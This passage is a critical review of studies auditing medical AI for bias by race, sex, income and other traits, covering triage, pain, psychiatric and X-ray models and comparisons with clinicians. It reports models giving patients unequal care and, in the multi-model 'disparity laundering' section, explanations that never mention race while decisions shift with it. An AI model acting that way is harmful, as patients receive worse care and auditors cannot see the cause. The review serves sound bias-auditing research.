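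A patient's stated identity had by far the biggest effect on recommendations for mental health assessment. GPT-4o's score for recommending one was 73.3% higher for homeless patients than for the same patients with no stated identity, and 40.6% higher for transgender men. The effects on urgency were much smaller. Across all nine models, describing the patient as Black, homeless, Native American or transgender raised the urgency score by 0.015 to 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1, or one or two more urgent ratings per hundred patients. The models also recommended advanced tests more often for high-income patients and less often for low-income ones, which is a more familiar pattern.

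The final version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, with 1,000 cases and over 1.7 million answers. UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports the same pattern, in which the models recommended more urgent care, invasive procedures and mental health assessments for Black, homeless and LGBTQIA+ patients, and more scans for rich patients. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* adds that the differences remained statistically significant after correction for the large number of comparisons, and puts the increase in mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ patients at six to seven times.

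A patient with no stated identity is an imperfect comparison. Doctors don't usually mention that a patient with chest pain is bisexual unless they think it matters, so a model may treat the mention as a sign that it's medically relevant. Comparing patients labelled bisexual with patients labelled heterosexual would remove most of that effect. The effect doesn't explain why high-income and low-income labels had opposite effects on testing.

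Other audits have found that some models recommend less care for disadvantaged patients. The Financial Times article *AI medical tools downplay symptoms in women and ethnic minorities* describes MIT research in which GPT-4, Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med recommended a much lower level of care for women, and sometimes told patients to treat themselves at home. In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, an audit of three Chinese models, Qwen suggested that women needed less pain medication.

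### Psychiatric treatment

*Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment* (Bouguettaya et al., 2025) tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and NewMes-15, a medical version of Llama 3 that runs on a local computer, on ten psychiatric cases. Each case had three versions, in which the patient's race was omitted, implied or stated as African American. A clinical psychologist and a social psychologist scored the answers for bias. Diagnoses hardly changed, but the models often proposed worse treatment when the case stated or implied the patient's race. NewMes-15 showed the most bias and Gemini the least. Schizophrenia cases received the worst bias scores, according to *Schizophrenia Diagnoses By Large Language Models Show Highest Likelihood Of Racial Bias*.

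Treatment plans in free text may reveal biases that a choice between "urgent" and "non-urgent" can't. But the psychologists scored 120 answers from four models, which were given ten cases in three versions each, so each model answered each version of a case only once. Two plans for the same patient can differ in quality by chance. The psychologists also compared answers across the three versions, and if they knew which version each answer was for, their expectations could have affected the scores.

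### How often a model disagrees with itself

An LLM can answer the same question differently each time because it usually picks each word partly at random from the most likely candidates. The noise floor is the share of answers that change when the question stays the same. Young and Matthews cite measurements by Bellibatlu and colleagues, who found noise floors between 2.5% and 23.7% across six models. For one system, the noise floor was 2.2% for decisions to move a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for caution with controlled drugs such as opioids.

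Many audits report a flip rate, the share of cases in which changing the patient's identity changes the answer. When Purkayastha and colleagues added demographic details to medical exam questions, 20.3% of answers changed across six models. Some of those answers would have changed even without the added details, and the flip rate alone doesn't show how many.

A model can treat patients unequally even when its flip rate is close to the noise floor. Suppose it recommends an opioid for a white patient 60% of the time and for an otherwise identical Black patient 50% of the time. If an auditor runs each version once, the two answers will differ 50% of the time (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5). But two answers about the same white patient will differ 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), and two about the same Black patient 50% of the time. The average noise floor is therefore 49%, so a gap of ten percentage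 points raises the flip rate by only one point. For any yes-or-no decision, the excess over the average floor is the square of the gap, here 0.1² = 0.01.

The direction of the flips is more informative. In this example, only the white patient gets the opioid in 30% of pairs and only the Black patient in 20%, which accounts for the ten-point gap. Random variation should produce about equal numbers of flips in each direction. Omar and colleagues' preprint has no noise floor because the models answered each question once per version, but averaging over 500 cases cancels out most of the random variation. Bouguettaya and colleagues had too few cases for averaging to do this.

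### Women and men in triage

*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, May 2026) measured flip rates and the direction of the flips. The audit used 9,346 pairs of triage cases built from the records of a Boston emergency department. The patients in each pair had the same symptoms, vital signs and medicines but opposite sexes and different first names. Five models assigned each patient a level on the Emergency Severity Index.

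All five models had flip rates above the preset 5% limit, from 9.9% for GPT-4.1 Nano to 43.8% for Nemotron 3 Super. DeepSeek V3.1 gave the woman the less urgent level 2.15 times as often as the man. The ratio was 1.34 for Gemini 3 Flash and close to even for GPT-4.1 Nano and Mistral Small 3.2. Nemotron slightly disadvantaged men, with a ratio of 0.92.

Changing the patient's name and sex altered the urgency level Gemini assigned in 11.7% of pairs overall. The woman was worse off in about 6.7% of pairs and the man in about 5.0%, a net disadvantage to women of less than two patients in a hundred. Nemotron's net disadvantage to men was about the same size, but a patient might object to Nemotron more because the same change altered its urgency level in over two fifths of cases.

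Noise can't explain Gemini's flips, because its flip rate fell to 0.5%, against a noise floor of 0.4%, when the researchers removed the patient's name, age and sex. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the flip rate in four of the five and made all five agree less with the levels nurses had assigned. In the radiology cases described earlier, step-by-step reasoning had removed the significant differences between groups, so its effect seems to depend on the task.

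*EQUITRIAGE* also shows that checking only calibration can miss a model's bias. DeepSeek had the strongest bias against women of the models tested, but its urgency levels predicted hospital admission about equally well for women and men, with a calibration gap of only 0.013.

### A pain audit that found almost nothing

Young and Matthews reached a different result in their November 2026 audit of pain treatment. In Study 1, four small open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) assessed six cases of acute pain. Each case had eight versions, one for each combination of four races and two sexes, and the researchers compared the other seven with the one about a White man.

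In a trial run, when the case included the patient's own pain rating, two of the models repeated that number every time and the other two did so in most answers. A copied number can't show bias, so the researchers replaced the patient's rating with a description of the patient's behaviour, such as pacing the room. The same problem could affect other audits.

No difference in Study 1 remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Pain ratings differed by at most 0.12 points out of 10. The opioid results were far less certain, because six cases were too few to rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The gap among human prescribers is roughly five points, so Study 1 could have missed a bias as large as the one in clinicians' records.

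Study 2 added the 50 usable Q-Pain cases and tested 17 models in 24 configurations, each a model with particular settings, such as reasoning on or off. The models included GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Beam, a large open model released in October 2026. None of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons across the whole study. Six were significant under a looser correction applied within each configuration, and all six favoured Black patients. For example, DeepSeek with reasoning on offered Black men an opioid about ten percentage points more often than White men.

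On the Q-Pain cases, the data ruled out a difference of more than ten percentage points in how often the models offered an opioid in 229 of 238 comparisons, and a difference of more than five points in 170. This is much better evidence of equal treatment than Study 1 provides, but in many comparisons a gap as large as the one among human clinicians is still possible. The average differences were mostly close to zero, and they are stronger evidence than the flip rates, which add little. In the typical comparison, the flip rate exceeded the noise floor by half a percentage point, which for a yes-or-no decision is compatible with gaps of about seven points in individual cases, in either direction.

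The cases may also have been too easy. The expert who wrote the 50 cases thought every patient should get a low dose of an opioid, and nine of the 17 configurations tested on these cases offered one to the White man at least 95% of the time. Human prescribing varies most by the patient's race for complaints like back pain, where the right treatment is less clear. An earlier study by an unrelated group tested GPT-4 and Gemini on 40 real pain cases and also found no effect of race or sex, but it didn't report how large an effect it could have detected.

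The choice of model affected recommendations much more than the patient's identity did. For the same White man, Gemma 3 12B recommended the high dose in 6% of its answers and Llama 3.2 3B in 93%. Even two copies of Gemma 3 12B differed by about 25 percentage points. One was a compressed version run on a local machine, and the other was a more precise version run by an online provider on different software. A hospital that audits one copy of a model can't assume the result holds for another.

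### Names, labels and other cues

A prompt can convey a patient's identity through a stated label, a name, a pronoun or a detail such as insurance status, and an audit's result may depend on which one the auditor uses. Contrary to their expectations, Young and Matthews did not find that names revealed bias that labels hid. When race was stated, the models' average pain ratings were higher for Black than for White patients in 15 of 17 configurations. When only names were given, this was true in 12 configurations, and the typical difference fell from 0.03 points to 0.02. The pattern fits the idea that models react to the word "Black" itself, but both differences are too small to matter to a patient.

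Testing a model with only one name per group can produce a false finding of bias. In Study 1, Gemma 3 appeared to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than White men's. The study used two names for White men, Greg Baker and Todd Walsh, and nearly all of the difference came from Greg Baker. The other groups' ratings averaged 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker's but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's.

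The cue used to signal a patient's sex matters in triage too. For two models, *EQUITRIAGE* changed the patient's sex without changing the name. DeepSeek V3.1 still gave women the less urgent level 1.57 times as often as men. For Gemini 3 Flash the ratio was exactly 1.00, so its bias against women appeared only when name and sex changed together. An audit that changed only the word "male" to "female" would have detected DeepSeek's bias but missed Gemini's.

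Studies that look beyond medicine have found similar results. Tonneau and colleagues, whom Young and Matthews cite, ran 14.8 million prompts and found that different cues for the same group had only partly overlapping effects. Vohra and Ravikiran compared hiring, lending and medical triage applications that differed only in the person's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant, but asking a model to rank people instead of rating them changed the results by about as much as the demographic effects they were looking for.

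Removing names and labels doesn't remove every cue to a patient's identity. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) tested 32 indirect characteristics of emergency patients, each in a positive and a negative form, and found discrimination through these proxies. Real hospital notes contain many such details.

### Comparing decisions with what happened to patients

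Most of these audits show that a model's answer changed, but not which answer was right. *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (UT Southwestern, 2026) describes how Philip Jarrett and colleagues avoided this problem by using patients whose later condition they knew. They took records from Stanford and from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston and paired patients who had seemed equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later got much worse. They then asked three open-source models which patient in each pair to see first. With neutral records, the models chose the patient who got worse well above half the time.

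The researchers then added one detail to the record of the patient who would deteriorate. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail. Describing the patient as a frequent visitor switched the choice to the wrong patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and caused harm in every model at both hospitals. Mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies switched the choice to the wrong patient in up to 9.5%. Young and Matthews list homelessness, age and substance use among the other details that caused harm. Race, language and insurance status did not cause consistent harm.

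Stigmatising wording lowered patients' priority more than neutral wording did in every case, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. But the examples differ in clinical facts as well as tone. One record read "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" and its counterpart read "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". The second patient has a higher risk of overdose and serious infection, which makes a lower priority harder to defend. Because the patients' situations differ, though, the extra drop in priority can't all be due to prejudiced wording.

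The finding about race also covers only one kind of error. According to Alexander, the researchers added details to the description of the patient who was going to deteriorate, and defined harm as that patient losing priority. If the word "Black" made a model more likely to prioritize that patient, the test would have counted the choice as correct. It could not detect a model moving a Black patient ahead of someone sicker, which is the error to expect from several other audits.

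### Teams of models

Some developers combine several LLMs into a team that discusses a case before deciding, hoping the models will correct one another. *Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) tested whether discussion also removes bias. The study used 120 real emergency cases from Beth Israel Deaconess, each in versions that differed only in the patient's stated race. Each team consisted of five copies of the same model. Each copy first gave its own answer, then revised it over two rounds after reading some or all of the others' answers. A final step turned the five answers into one decision.

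Before any discussion, switching a patient from White to Black changed the triage level in 6.2% to 10.6% of answers, depending on the model. These rates are low enough that noise could explain many of the changes, but not their direction. Llama gave the Black version the more urgent level 99 times and the White version 11 times. For Phi-4, the most balanced model, the counts were 63 and 26. These counts include repeated runs of the same 120 cases, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of separate patients would be.

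Discussion didn't remove the difference. Wang and colleagues combined five models with four ways of sharing answers, and in all 20 combinations the team's decisions were more urgent on average for the Black version. The gaps were small, 0.02 to 0.07 of a level on the five-level scale, so at most about seven patients in a hundred would move by one level. On cases with a recorded urgency level, single models were off by 0.7 to 1.0 levels on average, far more than the racial gap.

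In one set of runs with two of the models, the researchers asked every copy on the team to explain its reasoning. The final decision differed between versions in 62 of 720 pairs, but none of the 1,983 explanations behind those decisions mentioned race. Wang and colleagues call this disparity laundering, because each decision looks reasonable alone and an auditor can see the difference only by comparing the two versions. Removing race words before the final step hardly reduced the disparity, because the earlier answers already reflected them.

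### Whether more care is a benefit, a harm or a correction

Several of these audits found that models recommended more care for Black patients, whereas clinicians' records usually show that they receive less. Whether the extra care is good depends first on what kind it is. Most people with a serious illness would want an urgent rating, but a mental health assessment for a gay patient with abdominal pain may delay the right diagnosis and make the patient think the staff see their sexuality as the problem. More opioids can relieve pain or start an addiction.

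Wang and colleagues argue that extra urgency is a harm even when it favours a disadvantaged group, because care should depend on what the patient needs. They add that, in practice, moving one patient up the queue makes someone else wait. Unnecessary tests and admissions also expose patients to risks. Someone who mainly cares about closing gaps between groups may still accept a small shift towards patients whom nurses tend to undertriage.

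*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) offers a way to make the disagreement more precise by separating a triage decision into the probability that a patient needs emergency care and a judgement about how much worse it is to miss an emergency than to send someone in needlessly. If a missed emergency is *R* times as bad, the sensible rule is to send in every patient whose probability exceeds 1/(1 + *R*), which is 10% when *R* = 9. The study queries a model separately for its probability and its recommendation, then estimates the value of *R* that best fits its behaviour.

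An auditor could estimate the model's probability of an emergency, and the cut-off above which it acts, for each version of a case. If stating that the patient is Black raises the probability, the model is making a factual prediction that can be checked against later outcomes. If the probability stays the same but the cut-off falls, the model is in effect treating a missed emergency as worse when the patient is Black, which is disparate treatment whatever its purpose.

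The argument that the shift is a correction rests on evidence that nurses give Black patients less urgent scores than white patients with the same symptoms. But the models in these audits are given the symptoms and vital signs directly, so a model that replaced the nurse's score would have no earlier underestimate to offset. A correction would make more sense where the input itself is misleading, as when a pulse oximeter overstates the oxygen level of a patient with dark skin. A model that had learned this from medical research would raise the urgency mainly for Black patients with borderline oxygen readings, not for Black patients in general.

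Comparing the models with nurses' scores can't settle the question either. In *Disparity Laundering*, the models exceeded the hospital's recorded urgency level more often for the Black version of a patient than for the White version. *Disparity Laundering* treats the recorded levels as correct, so it counts these higher ratings as errors. If the nurses had rated some Black patients as less urgent than they were, a few of those ratings were improvements, and only the patients' later condition could show which ones.

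## Language models and clinicians tested on the same cases

The audits described so far mostly compared language models with each other or with hospital records. A few studies have given models the same written cases that clinicians answered in earlier experiments. This should be the most direct way to find out whether models or clinicians discriminate more, but the studies are small, they used models from 2023 and 2024, and their results conflict. Such comparisons from 2025 and 2026 are rare. Some newer studies, such as *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, instead test whether doctors change their decisions after reading a model's advice.

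### Nineteen published cases

In *Assessing Biases in Medical Decisions via Clinician and AI Chatbot Responses*, Kim, Cai and colleagues (2023) collected 19 cases that other researchers had used to test clinicians for bias. The cases came from cardiology, emergency medicine, rheumatology and dermatology, and the right care did not depend on the patient's sex, race or income. In May 2023 the team entered each version of each case into a new session of ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard, and kept only the first answer.

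The article reports results for five of the cases. It identifies the chatbots only as 1 and 2, but the second offered several drafts of each answer, which is consistent with its being Bard.

| Decision | Clinicians | ChatGPT-4 | Bard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is heart disease causing the chest pain? | "Very likely" for the Black man: 43 of 108; for the White man: 33 of 112 | Likely for the Black man, White man and White woman; unlikely for the Black woman and both Hispanic patients | Likely for all except the Hispanic man (unable to assess) |
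| Give a clot-dissolving drug? | Black man 52%, White man 48% | Yes for the White man; no for the Black man, Hispanic man and White woman; uncertain for the other two | Unable to assess any patient |
| Implant a heart pump until a transplant? | Average support out of 10: Black man 8.21, Black woman 8.11, White woman 7.78, White man 7.70 | A permanent pump for all except the Hispanic woman, who got no advanced treatment | Yes for the three men and the Hispanic woman; unable to assess the other two |
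| Is it lupus? | Black woman 89%, White woman 86%, Black man 84%, White man 78% | Yes for all four | Yes for both men; rheumatoid arthritis for the White woman; unable to assess the Black woman |
| Isotretinoin for severe acne? | Man 43%, transgender man 37%, transgender woman 34%, woman 24% | First choice for the man only | First choice for the man and transgender man only |

Some of the chatbots' answers look alarming. Bard, for example, recognised lupus in both men but neither woman, although the disease is far more common in women. The gaps in the clinicians' answers were mostly small by comparison. Their support for a heart pump differed by half a point between Black and White men, less than the standard error of that difference (about 0.6).

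Clinicians clearly treated one group less in only one of the five cases, acne, and both chatbots showed the same tendency. The acne drug isotretinoin causes severe birth defects, so caution may explain part of the gap. But clinicians chose it for transgender men, many of whom can also become pregnant, almost as often as for other men.

### A near-even split among doctors

These answers are hard to interpret. One example is the case about thrombolysis, treatment with a clot-dissolving drug, which came from *Implicit Bias among Physicians and its Prediction of Thrombolysis Decisions* (Green, Carney and colleagues, 2007). In the spring of 2005, junior doctors in Boston and Atlanta saw a photograph of a 50-year-old man, either Black or White, and read that he had chest pain and a heart tracing that suggested a heart attack. The hospital in the case could not open the artery with a catheter, so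 each doctor had to decide whether to give the drug. In *Response to Dawson and Arkes* (2009), Green, Carney and Banaji explained that they had made the case ambiguous on purpose, which probably accounts for the near-even split.

Of the 108 doctors who saw the Black man, 52% (about 56) recommended the drug, compared with 48% (about 54) of the 112 who saw the White man. Green and colleagues report a p-value of 0.68, so chance could easily explain the difference. Kim and colleagues' table gives the counts as 114 of 220 and 106 of 220, which can't be right because only 108 doctors saw the Black man. The two percentages happen to add up to 100, so the table also makes it look as if each doctor chose between the two patients.

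ChatGPT-4 recommended the drug for the White man and not for the Black man. It gave only one answer about each man, so random variation could explain this result, even though the contrast looks like extreme discrimination next to 52% and 48%.

Suppose a model recommended the drug at exactly the same rates as the doctors, in 52% of its answers about the Black man and 48% about the White man. A researcher who asked once about each man would get one of four results.

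| Result | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Drug for both men | 0.52 × 0.48 | 25% |
| Drug for neither man | 0.48 × 0.52 | 25% |
| Drug for the Black man only | 0.52 × 0.52 | 27% |
| Drug for the White man only | 0.48 × 0.48 | 23% |

This model slightly favours the Black man, but it would give the same pair of answers as ChatGPT-4 nearly a quarter of the time. An unbiased model that recommended the drug half the time for each man would give that pair 25% of the time. A badly biased model that recommended the drug for 60% of White men and 40% of Black men would give it 36% of the time. A single pair of answers is therefore little help in telling the three models apart.

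Testing more kinds of patient makes a false finding of bias more likely. Kim and colleagues gave the chatbots six versions of this case, but the doctors only two. An unbiased model with a 50% chance of answering yes would give all six patients the same answer only about 3% of the time (2 × 0.5⁶). The other 97% of the time, a researcher would find some difference to report. ChatGPT-4's actual answers don't follow a simple racial pattern, since it also refused the drug to the White woman. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* cites a study by Ito and colleagues that found no significant difference in GPT-4's diagnostic accuracy between racial groups.

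Repeating the question would have made the results much more precise. About 110 answers for each man would give a margin of error of plus or minus 13 percentage points, the same as in the doctors' survey. About 770 answers each would reduce it to five points.

Even then, the percentages would not mean quite the same thing. A 52% result from doctors combines many people, some of whom would firmly give the drug and some of whom would firmly refuse it, while a 52% result from a model comes from a single system whose answer varies between runs. The model's result also depends on its settings. If its underlying probability of saying yes is 51% for the White man and 49% for the Black man, and a hospital sets it to give its most likely answer every time, it will always treat the White man and never the Black man. That is a real problem for patients, but the size of the gap in treatment is a poor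 measure of how strongly the model associates race with the decision, since the underlying probabilities differ by only two points.

Researchers also disagree about whether the doctors treated the two men equally. The doctors thought heart disease was more likely to be the cause of the Black man's pain than the White man's, so Green and colleagues argue that giving both men the drug equally often was itself a disparity. They also found that doctors with more implicit bias against Black people were less likely to treat the Black man and more likely to treat the White man. John Tierney's *In Bias Test, Shades of Gray* (2008) describes an objection from Neal Dawson and Hal Arkes. They noticed that doctors with low bias scores strongly favoured the Black man, while those with high scores only slightly favoured the White man, so the supposedly more biased doctors treated the two men more equally.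 Green, Carney and Banaji replied that this misreads the statistics, which describe the trend across doctors, not their behaviour at any one bias score. Because researchers dispute whether the doctors' rates of 52% and 48% were fair, matching those rates would not settle whether a model was fair.

### Pain ratings and false beliefs

Deb and Rodman avoided the problem of single answers by running their prompts 25 times. In March 2024 they gave GPT-4 and Gemini Pro the two pain cases and 15 statements about race from the 2016 experiment on medical trainees. They also included the original trainees' age, sex and training year in the prompts, to create what they call synthetic twins.

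The median pain rating was 6 out of 10 for Gemini Pro, 7 for GPT-4 and 8 for the trainees. The differences between the three were not statistically significant, and neither were the differences between Black and White patients. The article doesn't give medians by race. *All Too Human* (Mitchell, 2024), a press release from Rodman's hospital, claims that humans and AI alike underrated Black patients' pain "across the board", which contradicts the article's main result.

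Gemini Pro rated 24% of the 11 false statements about race as at least possibly true (between two and three statements), compared with 12% for the trainees and 9% for GPT-4 (about one statement each). Gemini Pro's figure was significantly higher than the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other.

Deb and Rodman also found that Black patients were less likely to get a pain rating above 7 when the rater accepted more false beliefs. They report that this was equally true of humans and models, but the evidence for the models is weak. They analysed all the ratings together, and their published table includes no test of whether this pattern differed between trainees and models. The trainees alone could have produced it, since the 2016 experiment had already found a similar pattern in them.

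Another difficulty with the synthetic twins is that a model given a description of a first-year student may imitate the beliefs it associates with such students. That would be reasonable for studying how models portray trainees, but a hospital would want to know what advice the model gives when it hasn't been prompted to resemble one.

### Depression advice by sex and class

The most favourable result for AI comes from *Identifying depression and its determinants upon initiating treatment* (Levkovich and Elyoseph, 2023). The study used a case about a patient with three weeks of sadness, poor sleep and loss of appetite. Its eight versions varied whether the patient was a man or a woman, had a blue-collar or white-collar job, and had mild or severe depression. ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 answered each version ten times in June 2023. The human answers came from an earlier survey of 1,249 French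 primary care physicians.

The physicians prescribed antidepressants less often to women than to men. They also tended to recommend drugs alone for blue-collar workers and drugs with psychotherapy for white-collar workers. Neither version of ChatGPT showed a significant difference by sex or class.

ChatGPT gave nearly the same advice for all patients with the same severity of depression. For mild depression, ChatGPT-4 recommended psychotherapy alone in 39 of 40 answers, and for severe depression it recommended psychotherapy with drugs in all 40. Only 4.3% of physicians recommended psychotherapy alone for mild depression, while 48.3% recommended drugs alone. Levkovich and Elyoseph judge ChatGPT-4's advice to be closer to treatment guidelines.

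A decision-maker that applies the same guideline to everyone has little room to discriminate, which is an advantage. But the result may not hold when the guideline is unclear. Asking ChatGPT what a primary care physician *should* suggest may also have encouraged a textbook answer.

The same advice can also affect patients differently. Levkovich and Elyoseph acknowledge that money and practical difficulties may affect whether a doctor recommends psychotherapy. A physician who offers a factory worker only drugs may be acting on a class stereotype, or may know that the patient can't afford a therapist or get time off to see one. If ChatGPT recommends psychotherapy to everyone, patients who can't get it may end up with no treatment.

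ChatGPT-3.5, the older model, was less consistent, and the study is weaker evidence about its fairness. It recommended the combined treatment in 72% of its answers about severe depression and left out drugs in the rest, which Levkovich and Elyoseph consider a departure from guidelines. With 20 answers about men and 20 about women, the margin of error for a difference between the sexes is about 28 percentage points, so a gap as large as the physicians' could easily have gone unnoticed.

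It would be a mistake, here and in similar studies, to conclude that the model's gap is smaller because the difference was significant among 1,249 physicians but not in 80 answers from a model. To show that, the researchers would have to estimate both gaps and test the difference between them, and they don't report the size of the physicians' gaps.

### Patients whom the notes describe as difficult

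A few other studies compare models with clinicians on bias that doesn't come directly from race, sex or class. *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making* (Schmidt, Rotgans and Mamede, 2024) used experiments in which Dutch junior doctors had diagnosed cases based on real patients. In two of the experiments, the patient was either neutral or disruptive (for example, aggressive or distrustful), but the medical facts pointed to the same diagnosis in both versions.

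| | Correct, neutral patient | Correct, disruptive patient |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors, first experiment | 64% | 54% |
| ChatGPT 4.0, first experiment | 67% | 50% |
| Doctors, second experiment | 51% | 41% |
| ChatGPT 4.0, second experiment | 63% | 50% |

ChatGPT's larger drops in accuracy may each be due to a single case. Falling from four correct out of six to three in one experiment, and from five out of eight to four in the other, would give exactly these percentages. The differences between ChatGPT and the doctors were not statistically significant.

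In the same study, after doctors had considered a patient with one disease, their accuracy in diagnosing later patients with similar symptoms fell by about 15 percentage points, while ChatGPT 4.0's accuracy stayed the same. A model may therefore avoid mistakes that a doctor carries over from an earlier patient, but still be misled by what somebody has written about the current one.

More recent models have that weakness too. Huang and colleagues found in 2026 that nine leading models all recommended less intensive treatment when a patient's notes contained stigmatising language. They compare this with the 2018 experiment in which medical students and residents read such notes, but the comparison is indirect and doesn't establish whether the models or the trainees reacted more strongly. If staff write more harshly about some groups of patients than others, the effect of such language will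 fall mostly on those groups. Wang and Redelmeier (2024), in *Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence*, tested models on ten common errors of reasoning and found that the models' errors could be larger than those of practising clinicians.

### A fairer comparison

Several of these studies compare people and software from different periods. The thrombolysis case compares doctors from 2005 with chatbots from 2023, and young doctors today may well have heard more about racial bias than those in the survey had. Companies have also replaced ChatGPT-3.5, Bard and the 2024 version of Gemini Pro, so a hospital can't use their results to predict how a model it could buy now would behave.

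The doctors and the models often had different information and different ways to answer. Green and colleagues showed a photograph, whereas Kim and colleagues stated the patient's race in words. In the heart-pump case, clinicians rated their support for a temporary pump from 0 to 10, while ChatGPT-4 recommended a permanent one. Bard could decline to answer about thrombolysis, but the doctors had to choose. Bard's six refusals treated patients equally in one sense, but they gave no guidance on treating a heart attack.

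Another disadvantage of old published cases is that a model may have seen them in training, along with articles explaining that they test for bias. Young and Matthews wrote six new pain cases for their audit, so no model could have already learned the exact text. People can also recognise a test. In the thrombolysis experiment, 67 of the 287 doctors who finished had heard something about its purpose from colleagues. Among these 67, doctors with more implicit bias were more likely to treat the Black man, the reverse of the pattern among the other doctors. Green and colleagues left the 67 out of their main results.

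A better experiment would use perhaps 20 new cases, written by clinicians, on which good doctors could disagree. Practising clinicians and current models would read the same text and choose from the same answers. Each clinician would see each case once, with a randomly chosen patient identity, and some unrelated cases would help hide the study's purpose. The researchers would use several names for each group, as Young and Matthews recommend, and test the version of the model that a hospital plans to use.

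An experiment would need a large but manageable number of clinicians to detect a racial gap in treatment. Suppose clinicians recommend a treatment to 50% of White patients and 45% of Black patients, roughly the gap in opioid prescribing. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the experiment would need about 1,560 answers for each group of patients, or about 160 clinicians answering 20 cases each. A model could answer each of the same cases hundreds of times, which would reduce its margin of error for those cases to about one percentage point.

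The researchers would then subtract the model's gap from the clinicians'. If the clinicians' gap were five points, give or take 3.5, and the model's were one point, give or take one, the difference would be four points, give or take about 3.6. That would be reasonable evidence that the model was less biased on these cases. If the model's gap were two points instead, the difference would be three points, which is less than the same margin, and the researchers could not tell which was fairer.

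Some of the cases should come from real patients whose outcomes the researchers know. They could then check whether the clinicians and the model were wrong more often for one group, as well as whether their answers changed with the patient's identity.

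## Patients who belong to more than one disadvantaged group

Tests that separately compare women with men and Black patients with White patients can miss harm to Black women. The American legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw described this problem in 1989 in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*. She cited a lawsuit by five Black women against General Motors. The company hired no Black women before 1964, and when it laid off its newest workers in a recession, all the Black women hired after 1970 lost their jobs. The court found no sex discrimination because General Motors had employed women before 1964, though they were White. It also refused to let the plaintiffs combine race and sex in a single claim. Crenshaw called the overlap of race and sex discrimination intersectionality. An intersectional group is one defined by two or more attributes together, such as Black women.

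The same thing can happen in a medical test. Suppose a system reads scans from 400 ill patients, 100 in each of four groups, and misses the illness in 60.

| Missed | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 20 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 15% |
| Black | 10 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 15% |
| Both races | 15% | 15% | 15% |

The system in this example misses illness in Black women twice as often as in White women or Black men, and it does just as badly for White men. An auditor who looks only at the totals for each race and each sex would therefore call it fair. Comparing Black women only with White men, as several studies do, would also show no gap.

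Black women can also fare worst because two ordinary gaps add up. If the system missed 10 White men, 15 White women, 15 Black men and 20 Black women, separate checks by sex and by race would each show a five-point gap. The two patterns differ in their interaction, which is the sex gap among Black patients minus the sex gap among White patients. In the table, the interaction is 20 points (10 − (−10)). When the gaps simply add up, it is zero (5 − 5), and the separate gaps are enough to predict how Black women will fare.

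### Missed disease on chest X-rays

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues looked for combined effects in three public collections of chest X-rays. They trained the same type of neural network on each collection and on all three together.

| Collection | Source | Years | Images | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston | 2011–2016 | 371,858 | 65,079 |
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital | 2002–2017 | 223,648 | 64,740 |
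| ChestX-ray14 | National Institutes of Health (NIH), Bethesda | 1992–2015 | 112,120 | 30,805 |

Only the Boston collection included data on race and insurance, and about 100,000 of its images lacked this information. In that collection, the networks more often judged ill patients healthy if they were female, under 20, Black, Hispanic or insured by Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. This error was more common for Hispanic women than for White women, and most common for patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid.

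Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues conclude that biases often compound, but add that the smallest combined groups did not consistently fare worst. Separate gaps that simply add up would also produce higher error rates in people with two disadvantages, and the study did not test for an interaction between them. In the NIH collection, the few patients over 80 fared worst overall, but among women the under-20s did, which is only a weak hint of an interaction.

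The study's margins of error are also less informative than they look, because they come from training each network five times and testing all five versions on the same patients. They measure how much the rates vary between training runs, but not how much the rates would change with different patients, which matters more for small groups.

### Base rates and label errors

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) argued in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning* that these data could not show whether the networks were biased. Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) also criticised the study in the same journal, in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*.

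One objection is that base rates differ even more between combined groups than between single ones. In the Stanford collection, 7% of images of White women over 40 were labeled "no finding", compared with 21% of images of Black women under 40. As with age alone, a network that learns this pattern will tend to miss more of the young Black women who are ill.

The labels are another problem. When other researchers compared the software's "no finding" labels with radiologists' own, the agreement score was as low as 0.76, where 1 is perfect. Labeling errors can create a gap in apparent missed diagnoses even if they are equally common in every group. Suppose the software wrongly labels 10% of healthy patients as ill. In a group of 1,000 people, 200 of them healthy, that adds 20 false cases to 800 real ones. In a group of the same size with 400 healthy people, it adds 40 false cases to 600 real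 ones. A perfect reader would correctly call all the false cases healthy, and so would appear to miss 2.4% of disease in the first group and 6.3% in the second.

If radiologists had overlooked disease more often in one group, the test could instead hide the bias. This is because a random split of the data gives the test set the same kinds of errors as the training set, as Bernhardt and colleagues point out.

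Glocker, Jones and colleagues tested part of this explanation in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023). They resampled the test images so that the racial groups had similar ages and rates of disease, then measured the gaps again.

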